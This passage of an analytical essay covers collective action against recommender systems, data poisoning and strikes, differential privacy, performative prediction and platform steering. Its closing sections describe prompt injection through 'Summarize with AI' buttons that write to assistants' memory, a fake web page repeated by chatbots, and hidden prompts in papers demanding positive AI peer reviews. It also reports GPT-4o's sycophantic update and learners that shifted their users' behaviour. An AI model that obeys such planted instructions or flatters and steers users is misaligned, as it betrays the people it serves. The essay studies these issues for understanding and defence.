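Fans of a little-known musician can use the same approach with their own data. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) trained a public version of the streaming service Deezer's recommender on 980,000 Spotify playlists. They simulated groups of fans who each added one new song to a playlist and changed nothing else.

The recommender learns which songs tend to follow which, and suggests only those that rank near the top for a given listener. Fans who add the song at random positions spread their influence too thinly for it to rank that high. They do better if they all place it just before the same popular track, or if each fan places it right after the rarest track in their playlist. Nearly half the tracks in the data occur only once, so one fan's placement may be the only evidence of what should follow such a track.

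The table shows how effective two of these plans were. Each figure is the share of test playlists for which the model recommended the song, divided by the share of training playlists that the fans altered.

| Playlists altered | Random position | After the rarest track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0 | 22.8 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 16.4 |
| 0.2% | 4.3 | 10.7 |

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report that groups with as few as 60 playlists can reach a figure of up to 25, about 40 times that of a typical song that appears equally often. Larger groups did better with the popular-track plan. The rare-track plan requires knowing which tracks are rare across the whole service, but public stream counts are a good substitute. A group with 1 percent of the playlists got more than 85 percent of the full effect using counts from 2024, even though the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017.

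The fans' changes did little harm to other listeners. Even when fans altered more than 3 percent of playlists, fewer than 15 percent of the new recommendations displaced a song that suited the listener, and no particular rival artist suffered. But the simulated service didn't try to detect the fans. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also acknowledge that stars, or anyone who controls many playlists, could use the method to become even more dominant.

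### Joining, striking and waiting for the next model

A person may prefer to let others do the work. In Hardt and colleagues' simple model, joining has a cost c, and people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit, so joining is worthwhile only if the collective's success S(α) is greater than c/(1 − γ). With c = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, success has to reach 0.4 before self-interested people will join. Above that level the collective sustains itself, but until then someone has to reward the early members. A fan who leaves the playlist alone enjoys the musician's success just as much as one who helps, so γ is 1 and no amount of success makes joining worthwhile. Such campaigns depend on goodwill and on keeping the effort very small.

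More members don't always help, either. According to *Sync or Sink* (2025), mistakes in carrying out the plan weaken a collective, especially mistakes that affect the labels, so organisers may do better to coordinate a small group well than to expand. Real campaigns also tend to split into groups with different plans. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on success that each group can compute while knowing only part of what the others are doing.

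Users can also withhold their data, which Nicholas Vincent and colleagues studied in 2019 as a "data strike". A strike usually needs far more people than planting a signal does. If the excess error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, as it roughly is when no perfect rule exists, a strike by a random 10 percent of users raises that error by only about 5 percent. The effect can be larger if the strikers are the only source of some kind of data, such as the only drivers in a remote region. A strike also has the advantage that it doesn't involve supplying false data.

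Strikes and planted signals take effect only after the operator retrains the model. Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026), in *Test-Time Collective Action*, point out that users rarely control retraining and that an operator can train on data from before a campaign. Some campaigns therefore target the system already in use. In #DeclineNow, DoorDash delivery drivers collectively refused low-paying orders so that the algorithm would offer higher pay.

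### The same method as a backdoor

A planted signal is technically a backdoor, with the mark as its trigger. Suppose a freelancing platform finds 100 résumés with the same odd dash, all labelled "web developer". A scammer may have invented these people to sell fake profiles later, or they may be real web developers whom the model kept overlooking. The dash and its effect on the model's parameters could be identical in both cases, and no statistical filter could distinguish the two cases.

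Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because members legitimately share their own data to pursue interests that differ from the firm's. That description fits the members' motives better than it fits some of the strategies in the paper. Members who claim a skill they don't have harm the clients who hire them and the competitors who do have it. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner set a stricter standard by allowing only one change to each real playlist. They contrast this with shilling attacks, in which someone promotes a product through fake profiles and ratings.

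An operator that wants to treat the two cases differently needs information from outside the data. It can check whether the accounts belong to real people and whether the labels are true, and it can ask the members what they want. These checks take more work than running a filter, and asking works only if the members are willing to come forward.

### Privacy protection that weakens collectives

Operators can weaken collectives without meaning to. Differential privacy is a widely used safeguard for personal data. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and for any set of outcomes A,

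Pr[M(d) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ A] + δ

Here ε is the "privacy budget" and δ is a very small probability. With ε = 1, one person's record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. With ε = 15, the factor is over 3 million, so the formal guarantee means little.

Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, studied how the usual way of achieving this affects collective action. At each training step, the computer calculates how each example would change the parameters. It clips (shortens) any change that exceeds a threshold C, then adds random noise in proportion to C.

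Clipping and noise both hurt a small group with a rare mark. At first the model gets the marked examples badly wrong, so each one would change the model a lot. Suppose three members' examples would each push a parameter by 10 in the same direction, for a total of 30. If the clipping limit C is 1, clipping reduces the total to 3, and noise with a standard deviation of 2 can easily hide much of it. The noise also affects what the model learns from everyone else, but it hides less of a common pattern because many more examples contribute to it.

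To describe this in general, Solanki and colleagues measure the distance between the model's parameters and the ones the collective wants, θ*. After T steps, this distance is very likely to be at most

(1 − ηB)^T ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ + KσC/b

where θ₀ is the starting point, η the step size, σ the noise level, b the smallest number of examples used in any step, and K a factor that collects the remaining terms. B grows with the size of the collective. The first part shrinks as members pull the model towards their goal, but the second, which comes from the noise, never disappears. A larger collective reduces both. Raising C lets members pull harder but also adds noise. The formula assumes that the collective can choose new data at every step, which is more than ordinary users can do.

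In experiments on four datasets, the collective needed more members as privacy became stronger. Privacy also made most of the models less accurate, as the table shows for a medium clipping threshold. For résumés, the table gives the percentage of individual skill labels the model got right.

| Dataset | No privacy | ε = 15 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86% | 61% | 44% |
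| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank marketing records | 82% | 82% | 80% |

Solanki and colleagues conclude that firms can't use privacy to shut out collectives without making their own models uncompetitive. This is convincing for the photographs but not for the bank records, where even the strongest privacy setting lowered performance by only 2 percentage points. A bank could adopt that setting and weaken any collective among its customers with little loss.

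The researchers found no specific evidence that a company has used privacy in this way, but they cite cases in which large technology firms gave privacy as a reason for excluding competitors. They also note that employers can invoke privacy law to withhold workplace data from workers' representatives. Members of a collective may also want some privacy, since a leak could reveal who took part. In a simple cost model with arbitrary numbers, the collective does best at an intermediate level of privacy, where the noise doesn't drown out its signal and its members are still fairly safe.

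Differential privacy isn't a complete defence against groups of attackers or strategic users. A privacy parameter of ε for one person becomes kε for k people, so the guarantee becomes meaningless for a large group. Solanki and colleagues report that its protection against poisoning also weakens as the poisoned share of the data grows.

Other defences against poisoning create the same conflict. Trimming extreme examples or combining the votes of many separate models limits what any small group can do, whatever its reasons. If a platform makes its model withstand 125 false résumés from a scammer, it also removes the leverage of 125 freelancers with a justified complaint. The platform could give the freelancers another way to be heard, such as an appeals process or talks with their union, without leaving its training data open to scammers. But a platform willing to do this might never have faced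 a campaign.

### Who gets called an adversary

Security researchers generally define attacks from the operator's point of view. By their definition, a demonstrator who covers their face to avoid being identified by the police carries out an evasion attack, as does a fraudster who wears a mask to claim someone else's unemployment benefits. Kendra Albert and colleagues (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that attacks and defences therefore have political consequences. Some attacks serve socially desirable ends, and defences against them can help a system's operators suppress dissent or keep outsiders from investigating the system.

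Bhange and colleagues, for example, propose that users whose photos a platform often mislabels pool their queries to build an approximate copy of its classifier. The users then use the copy to find slight changes to their photos that lead the platform to the correct label. In security terms, this is model extraction followed by evasion, but the users want the predictor to be right more often. In simulations, the method closed most of the accuracy gap for the groups it was meant to help.

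Someone can be an adversary in the technical sense and still be justified, because an operator can forbid things it has no right to forbid. Whether they are justified also depends on whose data they change, who bears the harm, and whether the operator was entitled to the data.

Nightshade, a free tool that computer scientists at the University of Chicago released in 2024, is a difficult case. Artists use it to alter their pictures before posting them online. People can hardly see the changes, but a model that trains on enough of these pictures learns false associations and might produce a cat when asked for a dog. The tool's makers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures so expensive that developers will prefer to buy licences.

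In the artists' favour, they alter only their own work, and the tool doesn't harm a developer who asks first or leaves the pictures out. This makes it more a defence of their property than an attack on someone else's. But it may harm people who took nothing, such as customers of the image generator, or a researcher building a tool that describes pictures to blind people. The protection may not last, either. Bhange and colleagues recount earlier criticism that a developer can wait for a model that resists this kind of poisoning, and that nobody can improve the protection of a picture that someone has already copied.

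The Poison Fountain project, which began in January 2026, is much more openly hostile. According to Futurism, it gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead the programs that gather training data to a practically endless supply of faulty code. The project states on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Red Hot Cyber reports that five people are involved, some of them employees of major American AI companies. Both accounts rely on an anonymous source who spoke to *The Register*. A few months earlier, *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* had noted that there was little research on AI companies' staff as a potential collective, though it discussed more constructive projects.

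The project's members argue that machine intelligence threatens humanity and that regulation can't stop a technology already available worldwide, which leaves only "weapons". A sympathiser might add that AI companies collected the web's contents without asking, and that website owners may publish what they like on their own pages. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* raises the main objection, which is the risk of collateral damage. For example, a bug copied from a chatbot into a hospital's software could affect a nurse who had no part in scraping websites. Large companies can also afford better filters than small developers and universities, so those least responsible for the problem might suffer most.

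It is also doubtful that the project can do what it promises. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the project was inspired by research showing that a small amount of malicious data is enough. Red Hot Cyber attributes this research to Anthropic and dates it to October 2025, which fits Souly and colleagues' experiments with 250 documents. But those documents planted a backdoor, while the project is meant to make models worse at programming in general. Such indiscriminate poisoning does very little damage when the poisoned share of the data is tiny. Developers can also run much of the code they collect and discard what fails.

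The people behind Poison Fountain are adversaries by their own account, unlike the fans with their playlists. If AI is as dangerous as they believe, some sabotage might be defensible. But they would still need to show that training on faulty code makes AI systems less dangerous, when it might only make them less reliable.

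## Operators that shape the behaviour they predict

An operator usually has more influence over its users than they have over its model. A streaming service chooses which songs a listener sees first, and a lender sets what a borrower pays each month. These choices can change behaviour on a large scale, and therefore the data for the next model, even if nobody supplies false data, games a rule or joins a campaign.

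### Predictions that change their own data

Perdomo and colleagues use a distribution map, D(θ), to describe how the data depend on the deployed model. For each choice of model parameters θ, the map gives the distribution of features and outcomes that appears once the operator deploys that model, including any changes people make to game it. The operator doesn't know the map and learns about it only by deploying models. The basic theory assumes that the same model always leads to the same distribution, whatever came before it.

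The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is a single case, with its features and outcome. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that appear after it is deployed, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

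An operator can check for stability by collecting new data, retraining and seeing whether the model changes. It can't check for optimality this way, because the data don't show how people would have reacted to a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which nothing we hear challenges what we believe. If a lender charges risky borrowers high rates and they default as often as it predicted, it will find no reason in its records to doubt the model, even though lower rates might have prevented many of the defaults.

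### When retraining settles down

In each round of retraining, the operator chooses the model with the smallest expected loss on the data that resulted from deploying the previous model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is below 1.

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data change in response to the model. If the parameters move by a distance of 1, the distribution moves by at most ε, measured as the average distance cases would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. The number β limits how much training changes in response to the data. If a case changes by 1, the gradient of its loss changes by at most β. Finally, γ describes how steeply the loss curves upward around its minimum. The larger γ is, the less a change in the data moves the best parameters.

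Changing the model by 1 therefore moves the data by up to ε, which changes the gradient by up to εβ, which moves the next model by up to εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, every round brings the model closer to the stable one, θ*. After k rounds,

‖θₖ − θ*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖

Removing more than 90 percent of the initial distance takes at most four rounds with a ratio of 0.5, but can take 22 with a ratio of 0.9.

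If the ratio is above 1, retraining can overshoot. Suppose a navigation service predicts the delay on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high. If the service predicts θ minutes, the actual delay is 10 − 1.5θ. A prediction of 4 minutes comes true. But if the service starts by predicting 5, it observes a delay of 2.5, predicts that next, and then observes 6.25, 0.625 and about 9.1, so its predictions get worse with each round of retraining.

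The theorem also requires people to respond smoothly, which they often don't. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that the distribution jumps when people act on a prediction only above a threshold, as doctors and schools often do. Suppose a patient's risk of a complication is 40 percent without treatment and 10 percent with it, and the doctor treats anyone whose predicted risk is at least 30 percent. A prediction of 40 percent leads to treatment, which lowers the risk to 10 percent, but a prediction of 10 percent leaves the patient untreated, with a risk of 40 percent. No prediction matches the resulting risk, and retraining alternates between 10 and 40 percent for ever.

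An operator can still achieve a weaker kind of stability by choosing at random among several models. In the example, a hospital could predict 30 percent a third of the time and 29.9 percent otherwise. The doctor then treats a third of the patients, 30 percent of all patients have the complication, and no fixed prediction would have done noticeably better on the combined records. Farina and Perdomo give a method for finding such a mixture however people respond, provided the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). It needs about d log(1/τ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and τ is the error the operator will tolerate. With d = 10 and τ = 0.001, this is about 70, ignoring constant and smaller factors. Earlier methods needed a number of deployments that grew as a power of 1/τ. Needing fewer deployments is useful because a large platform may be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen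 times a year.

The operator can average the models in this mixture to get a single stable model if εβ/γ is at most 1 and the theorem's other conditions hold. When the ratio is well above 1, finding such a model can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

However, stability may do little to help the people concerned. The hospital's predictions are right on average, but two thirds of its patients go without a treatment that would have cut their risk by three quarters.

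### Learning and steering

Suppose a video service uses a single number, θ, to predict how many minutes a person will watch each evening. When it predicts more viewing, it queues more videos, so people watch for longer and their viewing times vary less. Suppose viewing time has mean 10 + 0.5θ and variance 30 − θ, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the actual time. The expected loss is then the variance plus the squared difference between the prediction and the mean.

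If the service starts from 0 and keeps retraining, it predicts 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 minutes, and eventually settles at 20. People then watch for 20 minutes on average with a variance of 10, so the risk is 10. The service could instead predict 22.

| Prediction | People it is tested on | Mean | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Used to a prediction of 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 22 | Used to a prediction of 20 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
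| 22 | Used to a prediction of 22 | 21 | 8 | 9 |

Predicting 22 does worse than predicting 20 on current data, but better once people have responded to it, and no other prediction has a lower performative risk. It is still a minute too high on average, but people have become so much more predictable that the improvement outweighs this error. If the service retrained, its prediction would move back towards 20, so the optimal model in this case isn't stable.

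Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two effects by splitting the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts, where φ is the model now in use:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

With φ = 20 and θ = 22, this gives 14 + (9 − 14) = 9. The first term is the loss on current data, and reducing it is learning in the usual sense. The bracketed term is the change in loss from moving people's behaviour, and reducing it is steering.

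Steering can do more harm than adding a few minutes of video watching. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, and the coin can stand for whether a borrower defaults. Half of the borrowers look risky, and 70 percent of them would default if predictions had no effect, compared with 30 percent of the others. Every 10 points by which a prediction differs from 50 percent moves the true rate one more point in the same direction. The stable model correctly predicts that about 72.2 percent of the risky group will default. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts 75 percent, although the true rate is then 72.5 percent. A lender that cared only about accuracy would therefore exaggerate the risk in this group and cause some extra defaults (while preventing as many in the other group), because outcomes are easier to predict when they are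 closer to certain.

### How much an operator can steer

A small blog that recommends videos can't change how a country spends its evenings. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure this kind of influence by asking how far an operator could change its participants' data if it changed its algorithm:

P = max over f of the average over participants u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

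Here f is any algorithm the operator could switch to, z(u) is participant u's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be under f, and dist measures the difference between the two. For example, four people might watch 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes of video, and a new ranking might change this to 25, 30, 50 and 45, an average change of 5 minutes. If no other available ranking has a larger effect, the service's performative power is 5 minutes. Testing only one ranking gives a lower bound on performative power, since another might have a larger effect.

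The definition doesn't require anyone to work out which market a company belongs to or who its competitors are, which is often the hardest part of judging the power of an online platform. It also limits what an operator can gain from steering. If θ_SL is the best model for current data and θ_PO is the performatively optimal one, then

PR(θ_SL) − PR(θ_PO) ≤ 4LP

where L is how fast the loss can change as the data change. An operator with no performative power can do no better than fit the data it has, just as a small farmer has to accept the market price for wheat.

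Hardt and colleagues also studied how competition affects this power when people adapt to a decision rule. In the earlier credit example, applicants would fake up to 100 points to get a loan worth 1, because each point costs 0.01. If a credit union offers everyone a loan worth 0.6, the lender's loan is worth only 0.4 more, so applicants will fake no more than 40 points. Competition therefore reduces the lender's power, while setting a separate target for each applicant increases it, because the lender can then push each one to their limit.

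When two lenders offer identical loans, each lender's power falls to zero in this model. Applicants go to the lender with the lower cut-off, so the lenders undercut each other until neither can go lower without making a loss. This result assumes that applicants can easily switch to the better offer. Predictions can still affect people, however. When many small firms share a market, the model predicts that they will end up near the stable point of the market as a whole, where each firm fits data that all of them have shaped. No single lender could then change the default rate much, but a borrower may still default because every lender charges them a high interest rate.

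### Moving a search result down one place

Measuring performative power outside a model requires an experiment. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used a browser extension that rearranged Google and Bing search results before the user saw them. For every search, the extension randomly chose an arrangement, such as one with the first two results swapped or the advertisements hidden. It recorded the position of each click but not the search query. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google.

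Google's top result normally got 43 percent of the clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24 percent, a loss of more than two fifths. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. For searches that brought up a box of products, the researchers estimated that adding advertisements and boxes and moving the top result down one place together reduced that result's clicks by 66 percent.

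The combined change resembles what the European Commission accused Google of in 2017, when it fined the company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. Google had moved rival services down, often by several places, and put its own products in prominent boxes. In the Commission's evidence for the UK, a drop of two places caused a similar loss of clicks.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. If a search engine measured quality by clicks, a mediocre result could therefore score well just because it was placed first. But position didn't fully determine clicks. Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the results that the extension moved there, which suggests that Google's order reflected relevance.

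The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. The study also measured single clicks, so it provides little evidence about whether reordering results changes what people want or believe.

### Two experiments on a political feed

Researchers have since tested this by altering social media feeds. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; revised version published in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied hostile political posts on X (formerly Twitter) in the summer before the 2024 US election. They used a browser extension to send each participant's feed to a language model, which marked posts that had at least four of eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices.

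After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds of randomly chosen participants for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved the marked posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 percent. In another, with 529 people, it added such posts. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer of the posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in the United States. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 percent confidence intervals that almost reach zero, but the shifts went in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. Nearly three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their feed.

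These results show how a feed can affect people when researchers choose the posts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to spend seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either the algorithmic one or a chronological one that shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. A total of 4,965 people completed the study.

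People who switched from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one became more conservative on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. They also used X more. Their party loyalties and their feelings towards the other party didn't measurably change. The researchers acknowledged to PsyPost (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026) that effects of this size are small by convention, but noted that they appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used such feeds for years.

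Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift. People who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept the same opinions as those who stayed. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, which they keep following after the switch. Consistent with this, people whom the experiment had moved to the algorithm had a 9 percentage point higher share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds too. Other explanations are possible, since people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who kept the default.

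If the explanation is right, it also undermines the assumption that the distribution map has no memory. Two people with the same feed setting would behave differently if only one of them had used the algorithm before. It would also help explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no political effect when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. That study could measure the effect of leaving the algorithm, but not any effect the algorithm had already had on users.

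### Steering that nobody planned

Neither experiment shows that X wanted to change anyone's politics. The algorithm favoured posts that get a strong reaction, and the average post in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as one in the chronological feed. The data can't show whether the political tilt was a side effect or reflected the owner's preferences.

An operator can end up steering its users through ordinary product testing. Suppose the video service wants to compare predictions of 20 and 22. If it tests both on existing records, 20 has the lower loss, 10 against 14. If it gives each version its own group of users for several months and measures the loss at the end, 22 has the lower loss, 9 against 10. The service will keep 22, and may never find out that 22 did better because it changed people's habits.

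David Krueger and colleagues described this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using the title's term for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. A learner that gets credit only for its next prediction has no incentive to change users to improve its later predictions. The incentive can appear when an outer process runs several versions of the learner for a while and copies the most successful. In small artificial environments, adding such a process sometimes made learners give up an immediate reward to change their surroundings in a way that increased later rewards, although their designers had rewarded only immediate results.

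Krueger and colleagues propose moving the versions between groups of users during training, so that no version benefits from changes it has caused. In the video example, the prediction of 22 would then be scored on people used to 20 and have a loss of 14. The prediction of 20 would be scored on people used to 22, who watch for 21 minutes on average with a variance of 8, and have a loss of 9, so the service would keep 20. Learners that had failed the artificial tests passed them with this change. The method works less well if the groups influence one another or if all the versions push people in the same direction.

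OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, when it released an update to the model GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and, according to OpenAI, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the added signal had weakened another one that limited flattery. Tests with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

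The training had rewarded approval, and flattery is one way of getting it. Nobody attacked the model, and the ratings were sincere. OpenAI's account describes a model that adapted to what users already liked, which is closer to learning the wrong goal than to steering users. It would become steering if the model got higher ratings by changing its users, for example by making them more dependent on praise. OpenAI published no evidence on whether this happened, and three days would have been a short time to find out.

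### Why defences against attacks miss steering

Defences against poisoning look for data that someone has falsified or that differ from the rest. The viewing times in the video example are real and come from real accounts, so they pass provenance checks. Filters for unusual records also find nothing, because everyone's habits have shifted together and now vary less. Even the median, which resists a few extreme values, moves when most people watch more. Searches for backdoors fail because there is no trigger, and training against altered inputs doesn't help when the people themselves have changed.

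A monitor that compares this year's data with last year's might detect a shift in behaviour, but it can't show whether the algorithm, the weather or a new hit series caused it. Retraining would fit the model to the new behaviour whatever the cause.

The operator also has little reason to look for steering. A lender that has trained a model on fraudulent records loses money and will want to know why. In the video example, however, steering lowers the error from 10 to 9, so the service's measure of quality improves. People outside the company may have a stronger reason to investigate, but they usually can't tell what the data would have looked like under a different algorithm.

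### Influence that people want

Arguably, a prediction is useful only if it influences people. A weather service, for example, hopes that people will take umbrellas when it forecasts rain. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two medical models. The first predicts which hospital patients will soon have to come back, and doctors follow up with the high-risk patients to keep the prediction from coming true. The second predicts which patients will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the predicted risk is high, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct.

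Influence isn't a fault in itself, as the objection says. But the hospital examples show that accuracy is a poor guide to whether influence does good, because the helpful model looks inaccurate and the harmful one may look excellent. If the hospital retrained its readmission model on patients whom the follow-up had kept from being readmitted, the model might rate such patients as low-risk, and they would lose the extra care.

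Fybish and Susnjak describe a disagreement about how operators should respond to the influence of their predictions. One view is that they should welcome this influence and direct it towards good ends, and the other is that they should model and counteract it. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi, whom they cite, finds both views unsatisfactory. Directing the influence may let the operator's values distort its predictions until nobody can trust them, while counteracting it may lose real benefits.

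A more useful question is whether the operator gains by serving people better or only by making them easier to predict. Patients who stay out of hospital have got what they wanted, and most would agree to the follow-up if asked. Viewers whose evenings have become more uniform may have gained nothing. Many cases are harder to judge, because people may come to value a habit that an algorithm gave them. Someone who has followed an activist for a year because the algorithm suggested it may now sincerely agree with them. It would be strange to treat the new opinion as less real than the old one, but the platform would still have helped form it.

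### What could limit steering

The best way to detect steering is a randomized experiment. A platform could keep a random group of users on an older or simpler version of its algorithm for a year and compare them with everyone else. The comparison needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, and about 17,000 for an effect a quarter as large. Large platforms can easily find that many, but outside researchers generally can't. Users also talk to one another, so the comparison group may pick up some of the change, and the experiment will then underestimate it.

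Independent researchers have been able to run some experiments on X without its cooperation or approval. EurekAlert! compares Piccardi and colleagues' extension to an ad blocker, since it changes what the user sees without the platform's permission. But participants had to use X in a web browser, and because the researchers didn't have access to all of X's posts, they could only add posts from other participants' feeds. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had kept to the assigned feed.

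Access to a platform's internal data would remove some of these limits, and European law now requires the largest platforms to give it to approved researchers. Piccardi and colleagues complain in the revised version of their study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, that platforms otherwise have sole power to study the effects of their ranking. But records alone may not be enough, because if a model always makes the same prediction for people with the same features, it is often impossible to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that researchers need to know what the model predicted in each case, and that it helps greatly if the operator randomised some predictions. Access rules will therefore achieve more if they also cover experiments.

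Operators could also give the model an objective that penalises changing people. If the video service adds 2 points of loss for every minute by which it moves average viewing away from the current 20, the penalty raises the loss for a prediction of 22 from 9 to 11, and the service does best to stay at 20. But the starting point is hard to choose. People would have watched for only 10 minutes if the service had predicted zero, so its predictions are partly responsible for the current 20, and the penalty would preserve that effect. The service would also have to know how people will respond to a model before deploying it. The same penalty would discourage the hospital from preventing readmissions, unless someone decided which changes to exempt.

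User controls leave this decision to the people affected. A switch for turning off the algorithm is cheap and respects people's choices, but evidence from X suggests it may come too late. About three quarters of the participants began the study on the algorithmic feed, the default, and those who left it for seven weeks didn't change their opinions. A control would probably do more if platforms offered it when people join, or if it also let them review the accounts they had followed on the algorithm's suggestion.

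Competition limits steering only if leaving is easy. People who move to another network lose their contacts and their history, so rival platforms aren't the perfect substitutes that the theory assumes. Letting users take both with them would make the platforms closer substitutes. But competing platforms might still steer people in similar ways, because viewers may choose the feed that is hardest to put down. In the credit model, competition helps applicants because a lower cut-off is plainly better for them, whereas people may not know which feed is better for them, and the feed itself may affect what they prefer.

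## Cases that cross the boundaries, and how law sorts them

Many companies want AI assistants to recommend them, and some have used an attacker's method to try to get those recommendations. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that ordinary websites were hiding instructions to AI assistants behind "Summarize with AI" buttons.

### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

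Such a button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The visitor expects a summary of the page, but the request also includes an instruction to remember the site as a trusted source. Many assistants have a memory, a list of saved facts and preferences that shapes their later answers. If the assistant saves the instruction to this list, the visitor may receive biased advice weeks later and have no reason to connect it with the button.

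Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means getting a language model to follow instructions that its user or operator never meant to give. It works because the model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and any documents as one stream of text. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to ignore instructions inside documents, though models still make mistakes. This training doesn't help against the buttons, because they put the hidden instruction in the box where the user normally types.

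In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found about 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software makes the buttons easy to add, and its makers advertise it as a way to get cited more often by AI. These figures include all attempts, whether or not they worked. The effect varied between assistants, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft's examples of serious harm, such as a small firm that loses its reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

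The companies want a better result for themselves, as a loan applicant does, and don't want the assistant to fail. But applicants who game a credit score change their own files, while these companies change someone else's record. Their method resembles a backdoor because the instruction does nothing until the user asks a relevant question. Unlike a backdoor, it doesn't change the model's parameters and affects only one user, who can delete the entry if they think to look for it.

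### A championship that never took place

A false web page can influence an assistant without containing any instructions. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a page about the best technology reporters at eating hot dogs. The page ranked the journalist first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers in Google Search were repeating the claim, but Claude was not. The chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke. After the journalist added a statement that it was not satire, their answers seemed to treat it more seriously for a while.

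The chatbots almost certainly found the page through a web search while composing their answers, because developers rarely retrain a chatbot within a day. This was therefore probably not data poisoning, despite the title of Schneier's post. Nobody else had written about the subject, so the page also had no competition. A false claim about a popular phone would have to compete with thousands of other pages, but a false claim about a treatment for a rare disease might face far fewer.

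The journalist wanted to expose a weakness and chose a harmless subject, but a company could use the same method to sell something.

### Instructions to AI reviewers

Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it, and some reviewers leave the work to a chatbot. In July 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 papers on arXiv that contained instructions to such chatbots in white or microscopic text. Ten simply demanded a positive review. Three dictated the whole review, including which minor weaknesses to mention.

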